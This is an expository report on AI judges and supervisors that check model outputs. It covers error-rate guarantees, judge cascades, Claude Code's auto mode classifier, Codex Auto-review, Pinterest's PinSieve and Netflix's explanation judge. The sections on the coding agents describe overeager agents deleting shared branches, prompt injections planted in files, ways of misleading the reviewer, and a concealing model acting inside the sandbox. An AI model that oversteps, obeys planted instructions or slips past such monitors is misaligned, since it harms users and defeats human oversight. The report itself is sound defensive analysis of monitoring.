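Simulated annotators were poor value on the same chatbot data with a target of 85%. Using five instead of one raised the share of settled cases from 60.9% to 63.2% but more than quadrupled the cost. The five-annotator cascade cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every pair.

### How many labels a guarantee needs

A guarantee requires the fewest labels when the judge and the people never disagree. If the true error rate were *e*, the chance of seeing no errors among *n* accepted cases would be (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 90% certainty that the rate is below *e*, this chance must be at most 10%.

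| To show an error rate under | Accepted cases, with no errors seen |
|---|---|
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 |

Each tenfold reduction in the error rate takes about ten times as many labels. A single disagreement raises the requirement for a 1% error rate from 230 cases to 388. Only accepted cases count, so getting 2,300 of them would take about 4,100 labelled cases if the judge settles 55.7%, as the summary cascade did.

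The minimum sample sizes in the table are enough only if the judge makes no errors. A judge whose true error rate is exactly half the target will manage that only about 32% of the time. To pass reliably, either the judge's error rate has to be far below the target or the company has to collect many more labels than the minimum.

To screen finished replies, the company needs a guarantee for one of the low error rates at the bottom of the table. Only 2% of its replies were bad in the first example, so a system that approved everything would meet a 5% guarantee. The example supervisor reduced the share of bad replies among those it accepted to about 0.2%. Even a 1% guarantee would say little about that improvement, because a supervisor could meet it while missing nearly half of the bad replies. A useful guarantee requires more labels when errors are rarer.

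A company needs fewer labels if it accepts a weaker guarantee. Badshah and colleagues lower the threshold as far as possible while keeping the number of errors among the accepted calibration cases, plus one, divided by the number of accepted cases, at or below the target. With no errors, this takes 20 accepted cases for a 5% target and 100 for a 1% target, less than half of what the exact bound needs. But the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. In their main tests, the target was 10% and the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9%. With an average that close to the limit, a company that calibrates once has a substantial chance of exceeding it.

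Their results also show that a stricter error target can greatly reduce coverage. On one set of human preferences, Llama-3.1-70B could settle 54% of comparisons at a 10% error rate but only 7% at 5%.

### Keeping up with a stronger judge

A company that already pays for an expensive judge may want to replace most of that judge's work with something cheaper and lose little accuracy, rather than secure a fixed error rate. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV, a decision model from TypeSafe, and GPT-6 Astra as the fallback. JEV compares two answers in both orders. If its average confidence across the two orders is below the threshold, GPT-6 decides without seeing JEV's choice.

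They set the threshold at 0.9, the lowest value at which the cascade's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of GPT-6's on 96 labelled pairs. They then applied it unchanged to 1,610 new pairs.

| | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat, safety and reasoning (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
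| JudgeBench: difficult knowledge, reasoning, maths and code (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| All pairs | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41% |

The pairs that went to GPT-6 contained 85% of JEV's errors. The cascade was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 alone, because JEV was right on some of the pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. A company should still expect savings more than accuracy from a cascade. In other tests of decision models, cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*).

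Choosing the threshold by observed accuracy proved risky. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew small labelled sets from a pool of 1,850 pairs, chose a threshold on each set and scored the cascade on the remaining pairs. In 40% to 50% of the draws, the cascade lost more than the permitted two points of accuracy, however many labels they used. The rule selects the cheapest threshold that seems acceptable, so it tends to pick one right at the limit or one that looked good by luck.

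Their remedy resembles the upper bound in *Trust or Escalate*. For each labelled pair they record a difference *d*: 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. The cautious rule accepts a threshold only if

mean(*d*) − 1.645 × *s*/√*n* ≥ −0.02,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* the number of labels. Even a pessimistic estimate of the loss then has to be within two points. With about 100 labels, this cut the chance of losing more than two points to about 5%. Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it to 0.6%.

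They then tried the cautious rule live on two new sets of questions where JEV was weak. One set came from maths, science, coding and instruction-following tests, and the other from a new part of JudgeBench. They used 100 labelled pairs to choose a threshold for each set. On the first set, a threshold of 0.9 lowered accuracy by exactly two points, which was within the simpler rule's limit. The pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3 points, so the cautious rule gave a threshold of 0.95. On the second set it gave 0.99.

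On the 570 held-out pairs, JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time, while the cascade and GPT-6 both scored 90.2%. The cascade sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost of using GPT-6 alone. With the earlier threshold of 0.9, it would have saved 38% and lost about half a point of accuracy. The cautious rule cost more but kept the accuracy, which is what a company would want with a weak first judge. But a cascade that matches GPT-6 still gets almost 10% of these questions wrong.

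### When confidence stops being informative

A cascade works only if the first judge has low confidence when it is wrong. This was often true of JEV, whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.83 on a test of whether answers matched supplied evidence, and 0.73 on JudgeBench.

JEV's confidence was a less reliable guide to whether its verdict was right when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. Li and colleagues found that AUROC was 0.76 on these pairs, compared with 0.84 on pairs in a matching style. JEV was wrong on 26 of the 151 verdicts with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 7 of 136 when the styles matched. A confidence threshold of 0.99 would have recovered GPT-6's accuracy, but it would have sent 76% of the pairs to GPT-6. On pairs that tested explicit formatting instructions, AUROC was 0.57.

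The worst case was judging whether general chatbot responses contained made-up information, with no reference text to check against. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91 and an AUROC of 0.498. GPT-5.4 did little better, agreeing 56% of the time with an average confidence of 0.96. No threshold can help here, and a company that calibrated on such cases would find this out because every threshold would fail and every output would go to a person. The danger is that a company calibrates a threshold on easier work and then applies it to these cases.

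Two methods from 2026 try to improve confidence scores that rank cases badly. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) showed that when confidence is estimated with simulated annotators, higher confidence does not always mean more agreement with people. They train a small neural network to produce a better score from the judge's probabilities under many different combinations of example annotations. The network learns from pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it disagreed, and is penalised unless the first scores higher by a sufficient margin. A wide margin separates the cases more clearly but is harder to achieve when the labels are noisy, so the method adjusts the margin during training.

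The network ranked better than any of the simpler scores tested. For Llama3-70B judging chatbot answers, it raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.70. But it needs about 3,000 training examples for each dataset. With five simulated annotators and five examples each, the method as described also runs the judge on all 155 possible combinations.

The better ranking did not restore the guarantee. Jin and colleagues tested two cascades on four datasets. Each cascade was supposed to reach 85% agreement in at least 90% of runs. With the learned score, only two of the eight combinations of cascade and dataset did so, and the other six reached the target in 43% to 82% of runs. Simulated annotators also met the 90% requirement in two combinations, but their success rates were lower in all eight. Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to poor ranking. In theory, though, stopping at the first threshold that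 fails protects the guarantee even when the ranking is uneven, although fewer cases are accepted, so ranking may not be the whole explanation. A company would be wise to measure how often its own procedure meets the target, using labelled cases kept out of calibration.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses choices among more than two candidates. If the customer-reply company generates ten drafts instead of two, the judge has to divide its probability among all ten. Several may be good, so even the best one may get a low score. In the paper's tests with Qwen2.5-72B, the ordinary method's success rate fell from 82% to 50% when the number of candidates rose from 5 to 20.

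The repair splits the decision into two steps. The company first uses the labelled cases to find how long a shortlist must be to contain the draft people prefer at least 90% of the time. If three drafts are enough, it keeps the judge's top three. It then measures how far the judge's top choice leads the runner-up and accepts that choice only if the lead exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold with the same binomial bound as before, so that the choice is right at least 90% of the time when the preferred draft is on the shortlist. Together, the two steps give a guarantee of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

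With ten candidate summaries and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, this raised the success rate from 73% to 96% and the share of cases settled from 50% to 64%. Without selection, the judge agreed with people only 52% of the time. The combined guarantee also assumes that the preferred candidate is missing from the shortlist less often as the judge's lead grows. Li, Zhou and colleagues found this approximately true in their data, but it could fail elsewhere. A guarantee of 81% still allows almost one in five accepted choices to be wrong, which may be tolerable for choosing between drafts but not for approving refunds.

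### What the guarantee leaves out

The error rate is an average over all accepted cases. Suppose the company has shown that its judge is wrong on at most 5% of them. If 90% of the accepted cases are routine and the judge is wrong on 1% of those, it could still meet the target while being wrong on 41% of the rest, which might all be disputed refunds.

In the JEV experiments, for example, the 96 labelled pairs led to a threshold of 0.7 with GPT-5.6 as the fallback. On the 1,610 new pairs, the cascade was about 0.1 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 overall. It was 0.8 points more accurate on RewardBench but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench, which supplied only 32 of the labelled pairs. The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each type of case that matters, which requires labelled examples of each type.

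The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration set, as if the company had drawn both at random from the same pool. Small departures from this assumption may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another, and it still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, though the users and the kinds of question were the same. A new refund policy or a new deployed model could change the cases much more, and the company could not detect the change from the old labels. Calibrating only on replies that the supervisor had flagged would violate the assumption from the start, because those are not a random sample of the replies the company wants to accept.

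Finally, the guarantee concerns agreement with people, who can be wrong or divided. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each chatbot comparison. On average, 90% of people sided with the majority on the comparisons that the cascade settled, compared with 82% on those it declined. The cascade was sensibly declining cases that people also found harder to agree on. But when the majority is wrong, a judge that agrees with it is still scored as correct.

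Labels can also be wrong. Li and colleagues had one team member re-examine disputed items without seeing the original labels or the judges' answers. On the test of whether answers matched the supplied evidence, JEV and GPT-6 both appeared to get 26 of these items wrong, but for 24 of them the evidence did not support the original label. If the customer-reply company's staff misread the refund policy in the same way as its supervisor, the calibration set will show their shared mistake as agreement, which counts as a success under the guarantee.

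## How do working systems divide decisions between model and person?

Besides setting the threshold for accepting an output, whoever builds the system has to decide which outputs the supervisor checks, what it reads before judging them, and what happens to the ones it flags. Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review check what coding agents are about to do and rarely involve a person. Pinterest's PinSieve looks for low-quality content and sends everything it flags to people. Netflix's judge of AI-written recommendations sends the ones it rejects back to the model that wrote them.

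### Following one action through Claude Code

When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, it gave an example from its log of agents that had gone further than their users wanted. A user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, picks those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the deletion is irreversible.

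Most of the agent's actions never reach a supervisor model. A fixed allow-list covers tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and code search. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control keeps the old versions and the user can review the changes later.

Users can add their own rules, such as one that always lets a code formatter run. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. A rule that allowed every Python command, for example, would let the agent use a Python script to delete the branches without any check. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and many of those permissions were this broad.

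Deleting the branches takes a shell command, so the request goes to the supervisor, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine go there too.

The classifier works in two stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first gives a one-word answer, yes to block the command or no to allow it, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the command runs. If it is yes, the same model rereads the text with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation because almost all of the input is the same.

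In both stages, the model follows a written procedure. It compares the action with more than twenty blocking rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. The blocking rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, disabling security logs and skipping reviews that protect shared systems. One exception lets the agent install software packages that the project already lists.

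Under this procedure, the classifier must judge a command by what it would do, however harmless it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must evaluate the script. It must also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A vague request to clean up branches therefore doesn't authorise a mass deletion from the server, so the classifier should block the command.

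### What the classifier doesn't get to read

Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so it doesn't receive any claim from the agent that the branches being deleted belong to the user or that the user implicitly approved the deletion earlier.

Anthropic also withholds the results of earlier commands from the classifier, including the contents of files and web pages, where attackers can plant instructions (prompt injection). Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier can catch this without reading the file, because the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords to an outside address.

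A drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a computing job called "abc123", for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

Anthropic tested the classifier with different inputs. It was worse at catching agents that overstepped when it also received the agent's messages and command results. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A supervisor's accuracy can therefore depend as much on the information it receives as on which model it uses, and adding information can reduce that accuracy.

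The agent has to read files and web pages. A separate probe scans them first and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

Another gap appears when the main agent hands part of a task to a subagent, which works under its instructions. To a classifier that sees only the subagent, those instructions look like a user's request, so everything in them seems authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while it is still clear that the instructions came from the main agent. This check can stop the task. When the work comes back, auto mode checks the subagent's full history in case a planted instruction took over partway through, but this second check only adds a warning to the results.

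### After a block

When the system blocks an action, it normally tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In the branch example, the agent could delete only the local copies or ask the user what they meant. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system asks the user to step in, or ends the process if the agent is running without a user.

In Anthropic's tests, 0.4% of harmless actions triggered a mistaken block. At that rate, an agent would run into one every 250 checked calls on average. Long sessions would be impractical if each mistaken block ended the work or waited for a person. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published.

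Before auto mode came out, one of those customers, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, wrote a tool that sent each action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90% of actions, and the tool sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode arrived and has since left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If that agent had escalated one action in ten, it would have spent much of the night waiting for answers.

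Retries also give a bad action more chances to get through. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and its misses are independent, an agent that tries three dangerous commands will get at least one past it 43% of the time. Real attempts at the same goal resemble one another, so the classifier would probably misjudge them in similar ways and the true figure would be lower. The added risk is still a good reason to limit retries, and Anthropic describes its limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

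### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the full system.

| Test | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

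Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one dangerous one. Adding the second stage would reduce the number of harmless actions blocked to about 40, but increase the number of dangerous actions missed to about two. Only about 8 of the 48 actions blocked by the two-stage system would be dangerous.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the true miss rate, which 52 cases can't pin down. A rate of 17% corresponds to 9 misses. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges contain the true rate:

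(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. The classifier could be missing one overeager action in eleven or nearly one in three. (The 6.6% for the fast filter doesn't match any whole number out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.)

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

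The synthetic test is larger, so its interval is much narrower, from 4.4% to 7.3%. The gap between it and the real cases is therefore unlikely to be chance. Sending secrets to a strange address is probably easier to recognise than going slightly beyond a legitimate request. Anthropic found that in cases of the second kind, the classifier often identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly.

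Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every request carefully.

### What has changed since March

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is the built-in starting mode for all interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283 onward.

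Anthropic has also given the classifier more information about the agent's surroundings. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the project's current status, which shows what could be lost. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier by default trusts only the working directory and the servers already linked to the project, but organisations can add others.

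Some decisions have moved from the model to the user. Under the new rules, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If the user has written an "ask me" rule for a tool, Claude Code never approves that tool automatically in any mode. When a session reaches the limit on blocked actions, Claude Code now returns to manual approval.

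The March error rates therefore describe an older version of the classifier. In a later study with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, but that study used different commands, so we can't tell from the two results how much the classifier has improved.

Some users also decide for themselves which actions a person should review. Vorwerck reports that Zhou reads each code review the agent writes before it goes to a colleague. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto checks every command by hand when working on live infrastructure. Mistakes would be more serious in these cases, so the cost rule also favours review.

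### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is limited by a boundary instead of a list of tools. It works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in permitted folders and run commands, but can't reach the network by default. Codex enforces these limits on the user's own machine (Bolin, *Inside the Codex sandbox*, 2026). The agent must ask before crossing the boundary, for example to download a file, edit another folder or visit a new website. Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of a person.

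In the April 2026 snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 reviews led to 7 refusals and 3 interruptions for the user. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that Codex usually stops for approval about 200 times less often than it would under manual approval, though the ratio depends on the task and the user's sandbox settings.

In this snapshot, the sandbox settles 93% of the actions before any model judges them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users who get too many trivial requests to adjust the sandbox boundary before making the reviewer more lenient. The adjustment should be narrow. A rule that lets the agent run one project's tests is fine, but one that allows every command beginning with "python" removes much of the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had written the "python" rule.

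The reviewer reads more than Anthropic's classifier does. It receives the user's messages, the relevant commands and their results, and the updates the agent showed the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, but rarely does. The extra information should help in a case like job "abc123", because the reviewer can check where the name came from. But it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's account of events and to any instructions an attacker has planted in a file.

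It is hard to say how much that exposure matters. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user had not approved, but Trębacz and colleagues don't attribute these errors to what the reviewer reads. In outside tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, 5.83% of prompt injections succeeded against Codex with Auto-review and none against Claude Code in auto mode. The agents also used different models, which may explain some of the difference. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the tests.

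After a refusal, the agent gets the reason and has to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. OpenAI ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. The second limit catches an agent that mixes acceptable requests with bad ones, since any approval resets the count of consecutive refusals.

A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if company policy doesn't allow users to permit that kind of action.

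### How often Auto-review is wrong

Trębacz and colleagues ran the reviewer on user-approved requests from OpenAI's own March 2026 traffic, and it approved 99.1% of them. Its false-alarm rate was 0.9% if the users were always right. But people approve nearly everything, so some of the refusals may have been correct and the true rate may be lower. Including actions inside the sandbox, which need no approval, 99.93% of actions went ahead.

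Trębacz and colleagues measured misses on synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in real traffic. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, and missed the other 9.7%. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when the attack tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, it refused only 90.2%. They say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

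OpenAI's 9.7% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's figure comes from 52 real incidents and OpenAI's comes from invented ones. Auto mode's miss rate was about three times as high on real overeager actions as on synthetic data leaks. OpenAI also gives no sample size, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for its figure.

Both sets of figures exclude actions that never reach the supervisor. A model that was hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review checks nothing, or make a dangerous request look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against this.

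The reviewer in the April tests was GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) reports that on 16 April OpenAI replaced the fixed reference to GPT-5.4 in the code with a dedicated model name, "codex-auto-review". This presumably lets OpenAI update the model without changing Codex, so the published error rates may not describe the model in use today. OpenAI says it has extended the system to agents that run continuously, where Auto-review is one of several layers of protection.

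### PinSieve sends its doubts to people

Blocking works for coding agents because they can try something else. Pinterest has to judge content that already exists, and its supervisor can only let an item pass or send it to a person for review.

Simple models and rules settle the easy items first. The rest, which Gao and colleagues call the grey zone, go to PinSieve, a small model with two billion parameters that reads both images and text. It doesn't write an answer. The system takes the model's raw scores for "yes, this is low quality" and "no", and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

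*s* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_no) + exp(*z*_yes)).

Pinterest automatically passes items below a threshold and sends the rest to human reviewers, who make the decision. It chooses the threshold to keep the miss rate within a target.

PinSieve passes 41.99% of grey-zone items without human review, compared with 20.48% for the module it replaced, so people's share of the grey zone has fallen from about 80% to 58%. Its estimated miss rate, 13.18%, is slightly lower than the old module's. Gao and colleagues report that review productivity rose by 25.7% and operating costs fell by 16.2%. Results also arrive the same day instead of the next, which matters because new items get most of their attention early.

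PinSieve still leaves people far more of the work than the two coding systems do, partly because it receives only difficult items, after simpler models have handled the easy ones. Pinterest also needs people's verdicts to train the model.

### What the teacher adds

In PinSieve, the teacher model takes items that people have already labelled and writes a rationale for each one that fits the human verdict and refers only to what is visible in the item. The teacher can't change the label and makes no live decisions. A small student model then learns to reproduce both the verdict and the rationale. When the student screens live items, the system uses only its score.

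In offline tests, Gao and colleagues compared several ways of training the student on 200,000 examples. With the miss rate limited to 10%, the original model could pass 10.77% of items automatically. Ordinary training without a teacher raised this to 38.85%, and the full method with the teacher's rationales raised it to 46.90%, with slightly fewer misses. The teacher clearly helped, but ordinary training alone produced about three quarters of the improvement.

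A teacher model that has to justify a human label may invent a reason, so another model reviews the rationales and marks each one to be kept, repaired or removed. In a sample, 92.2% of the rationales were faithful to the item. Of the rest, 44.4% seemed to result from mistakes in the human labels, and 38.8% were teacher errors that a second attempt could repair.

### Learning from a biased set of labels

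In PinSieve, people label everything the model escalates but see only a sample of what it passes, so they can miss its mistakes in the rest. The customer-reply company would have the same problem if its staff read only flagged replies.

Gao and colleagues correct for this by weighting each audited item by 1/*q*, where *q* was its chance of selection. If auditors check one passed item in a hundred and find five bad ones, the estimate counts them as 500. The system has to record *q* for each item at the time of selection, since nobody could reconstruct it later.

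Retraining needs similar care, because a model retrained with a focus on the items it got wrong can miss far more bad items than one retrained on a random sample. In a stress test on the last of six months of data, if the half of the items with the lowest scores had passed automatically, the model retrained on its errors would have missed 71.9% of the bad ones, compared with 15.6% for the model retrained on a random sample. The known errors came from a distorted sample, and Gao and colleagues think the model learned the distortion.

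Pinterest's own method mixes random items with uncertain and recent ones. It rejects any training batch whose share of bad items or spread of scores differs too much from live traffic. In the same kind of test, but with results averaged over the monthly updates, a model that never changed missed 21.7% of bad items, one retrained on random samples missed 17.7%, and one retrained on the controlled mixture missed 13.3%. These results come from replaying old data. Before Pinterest uses a new model, it has to pass a trial alongside the live one.

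### Netflix drops what it can't fix

Netflix uses a language model to write short explanations of its recommendations, for example that a film is a warm holiday romance much like one the member has watched. A misleading explanation could reach many people, because the system writes each one for a title and not for an individual member. During experiments, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, too many for people to read.

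*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks the model-written explanations that accompany its recommendations. Netflix has a separately tuned judge model for each of three essential criteria, which it keeps confidential. Each judge returns a pass or a fail with a reason, and an explanation has to pass all three. If it fails, the system adds the reason to the instructions of the model that wrote it and asks for another draft. After three unsuccessful retries, Netflix drops the explanation and shows the title without one.

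No person takes part in these decisions. Netflix can work this way because a missing explanation does very little harm, while a bad one damages members' trust. People write the criteria, label the examples the judge learns from and re-score a weekly sample, and they must approve any change to the judge's instructions. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a summary of Netflix's blog post from October, mentions that Netflix has also added fixed rules outside the judge, such as not using certain kinds of titles for comparison.

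More than 75% of explanations passed within three retries. Kong and colleagues chose that limit after letting four models revise 1,000 explanations up to twelve times. The three stronger models got at least 80% of the possible improvement within three or four retries. The weakest model's pass rate was still below 50% after twelve, so retries don't make up for a weak model.

Because the judge's reasons guide the next draft, a correct verdict with a wrong reason can do harm. If an explanation misdescribes a film and the judge rejects it for its tone, the writing model will change the tone and leave the mistake in place.

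Netflix therefore tunes its judges on reasons as well as verdicts. It began with about 900 explanations that people had labelled, with a written reason for every failure. After each trial, another model compares the judge's reasons with the human ones, and a third model rewrites the judge's criteria to correct its mistakes. The system keeps the version with the highest score on

3 × (share of bad explanations rejected) + (share of good ones passed) + (share of bad ones rejected for the right reason).

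Catching bad explanations gets three times the weight of the other terms because a good explanation that fails can simply try again.

Kong and colleagues compared tuning the judge on verdicts and the reasons for them with tuning it on verdicts alone. On one criterion, including the reasons led the judge to catch more bad explanations but also to reject more good ones. On another, neither method helped because the original instructions were already so good. On the third, tuning on verdicts alone made the judge worse at every step, while including the reasons improved it.

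In a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, explanations increased viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and the share of sessions in which people found something to play by 0.3%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the trial shows that the whole system was useful but not how much the judge contributed.

### Choosing among the designs

The customer-reply company could combine these designs. It can ask for another draft, as Netflix does, but it can't drop the reply, because a customer is waiting. A reply that fails two or three times should go to a person. Replies that promise large refunds could skip the supervisor and go straight to staff, as Claude Code leaves some actions to the user. The company would also have to audit accepted replies at a known rate, as Pinterest does. It would have to keep the number of retries small too, since the supervisor might wrongly accept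 any new draft.

| | What the supervisor checks | What does the checking | What a person sees | What happens on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Shell commands, web requests and other actions that no rule has already settled | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, first with a yes-or-no answer and then with reasoning | Actions reserved for the user, and requests for approval after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer path |
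| Codex Auto-review | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary | A separate Codex agent, which ran on GPT-5.4 in the April 2026 tests | Questions from an agent that finds no safer path, and a warning when repeated refusals end its turn | The agent gets the reason and finds a safer approach or asks the user |
| PinSieve | Content that simpler models couldn't settle | A small model trained with a teacher's rationales | Every flagged item (about 58% of the grey zone) and a sample of the rest | A person decides |
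| Netflix's judge | Every AI-written explanation | A language model with separately tuned instructions for each of three criteria | A weekly sample, and proposed changes to the judge's instructions | The writing model tries again up to three times, and then Netflix drops the explanation |

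## Should the supervisor be stronger than the model it checks, or different from it?

Anthropic and OpenAI both check their coding agents with their own models. These supervisors are strong, but they may make the same mistakes as the agents. Ideally, a supervisor would be strong enough to reach the right verdict and different enough from the agent to make its mistakes on other items. These goals partly conflict because strong models tend to be wrong in similar ways.

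### Some verdicts have to be worked out

A supervisor can judge some things from the text alone. Even a cheap model can tell that a reply to a customer is rude or leaves out the order number. But to decide whether a refund of $84.60 is correct, the supervisor has to apply the refund policy to the order and calculate the amount.

Weaker judges are less accurate than stronger ones when they have to work out the answer. The decision model JEV, for example, matched GPT-6 on RewardBench's pairs of chatbot answers but was almost 12 points behind on the difficult problems in JudgeBench. *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a 2025 paper on models that check solutions, also found that models which solve more problems are generally more accurate at judging other models' solutions.

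In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model as a judge, treating its answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong. It also overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

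A weak supervisor at the customer-reply company would block correct refunds that it couldn't work out and approve wrong ones that matched its own miscalculation. A stronger model would block fewer correct refunds. It might also approve fewer wrong ones, depending on whether it makes the same miscalculation.

### When checking is easier than producing

A supervisor does not need to be stronger than the deployed model if checking an output takes less skill or effort than producing it. OpenAI relies on this when it uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it.

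In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported how people rated the reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 could read only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Letting it read the whole repository and run code helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

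They also measured how much computation checking takes. They collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then gave GPT-5.1-Codex different amounts of computation to find them again. It found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens that the writing model had used. Additional computation mostly reduced false alarms.

The reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the known problems in code written by Codex than in human-written code, and that share fell faster as the reviewer's computation was cut. This could be because Codex and the reviewer have the same blind spots or just because the bugs in Codex's code are harder to find, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

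In everyday use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But the errors that matter most when a model reviews its own work are the ones that the writing model and every reviewer overlook. These errors generate no comments, so neither the rates above nor a test set built from earlier comments can reveal them.

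A supervisor that is too weak to judge an answer may still help improve it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model criticised a larger model's answer, and the larger model then revised it. The small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved only 24 of 60 competition maths problems by itself. With its criticism, Qwen3-8B went from 43 correct answers to 45. On a test of following instructions, criticism from a different small model raised the larger model's score from 61.6% to 72.1%.

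Some of this improvement probably came from having a second attempt. The tests didn't include revision without criticism, so they don't show how much. When the larger model had sixteen attempts at each instruction-following task, it solved 77.8% of the tasks at least once without revising. With revision, it solved 88.0%, even when the researchers chose criticism that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. A weak model might therefore be useful for sending a draft back, which is much easier than deciding whether the company can rely on the draft.

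### What shared errors cost

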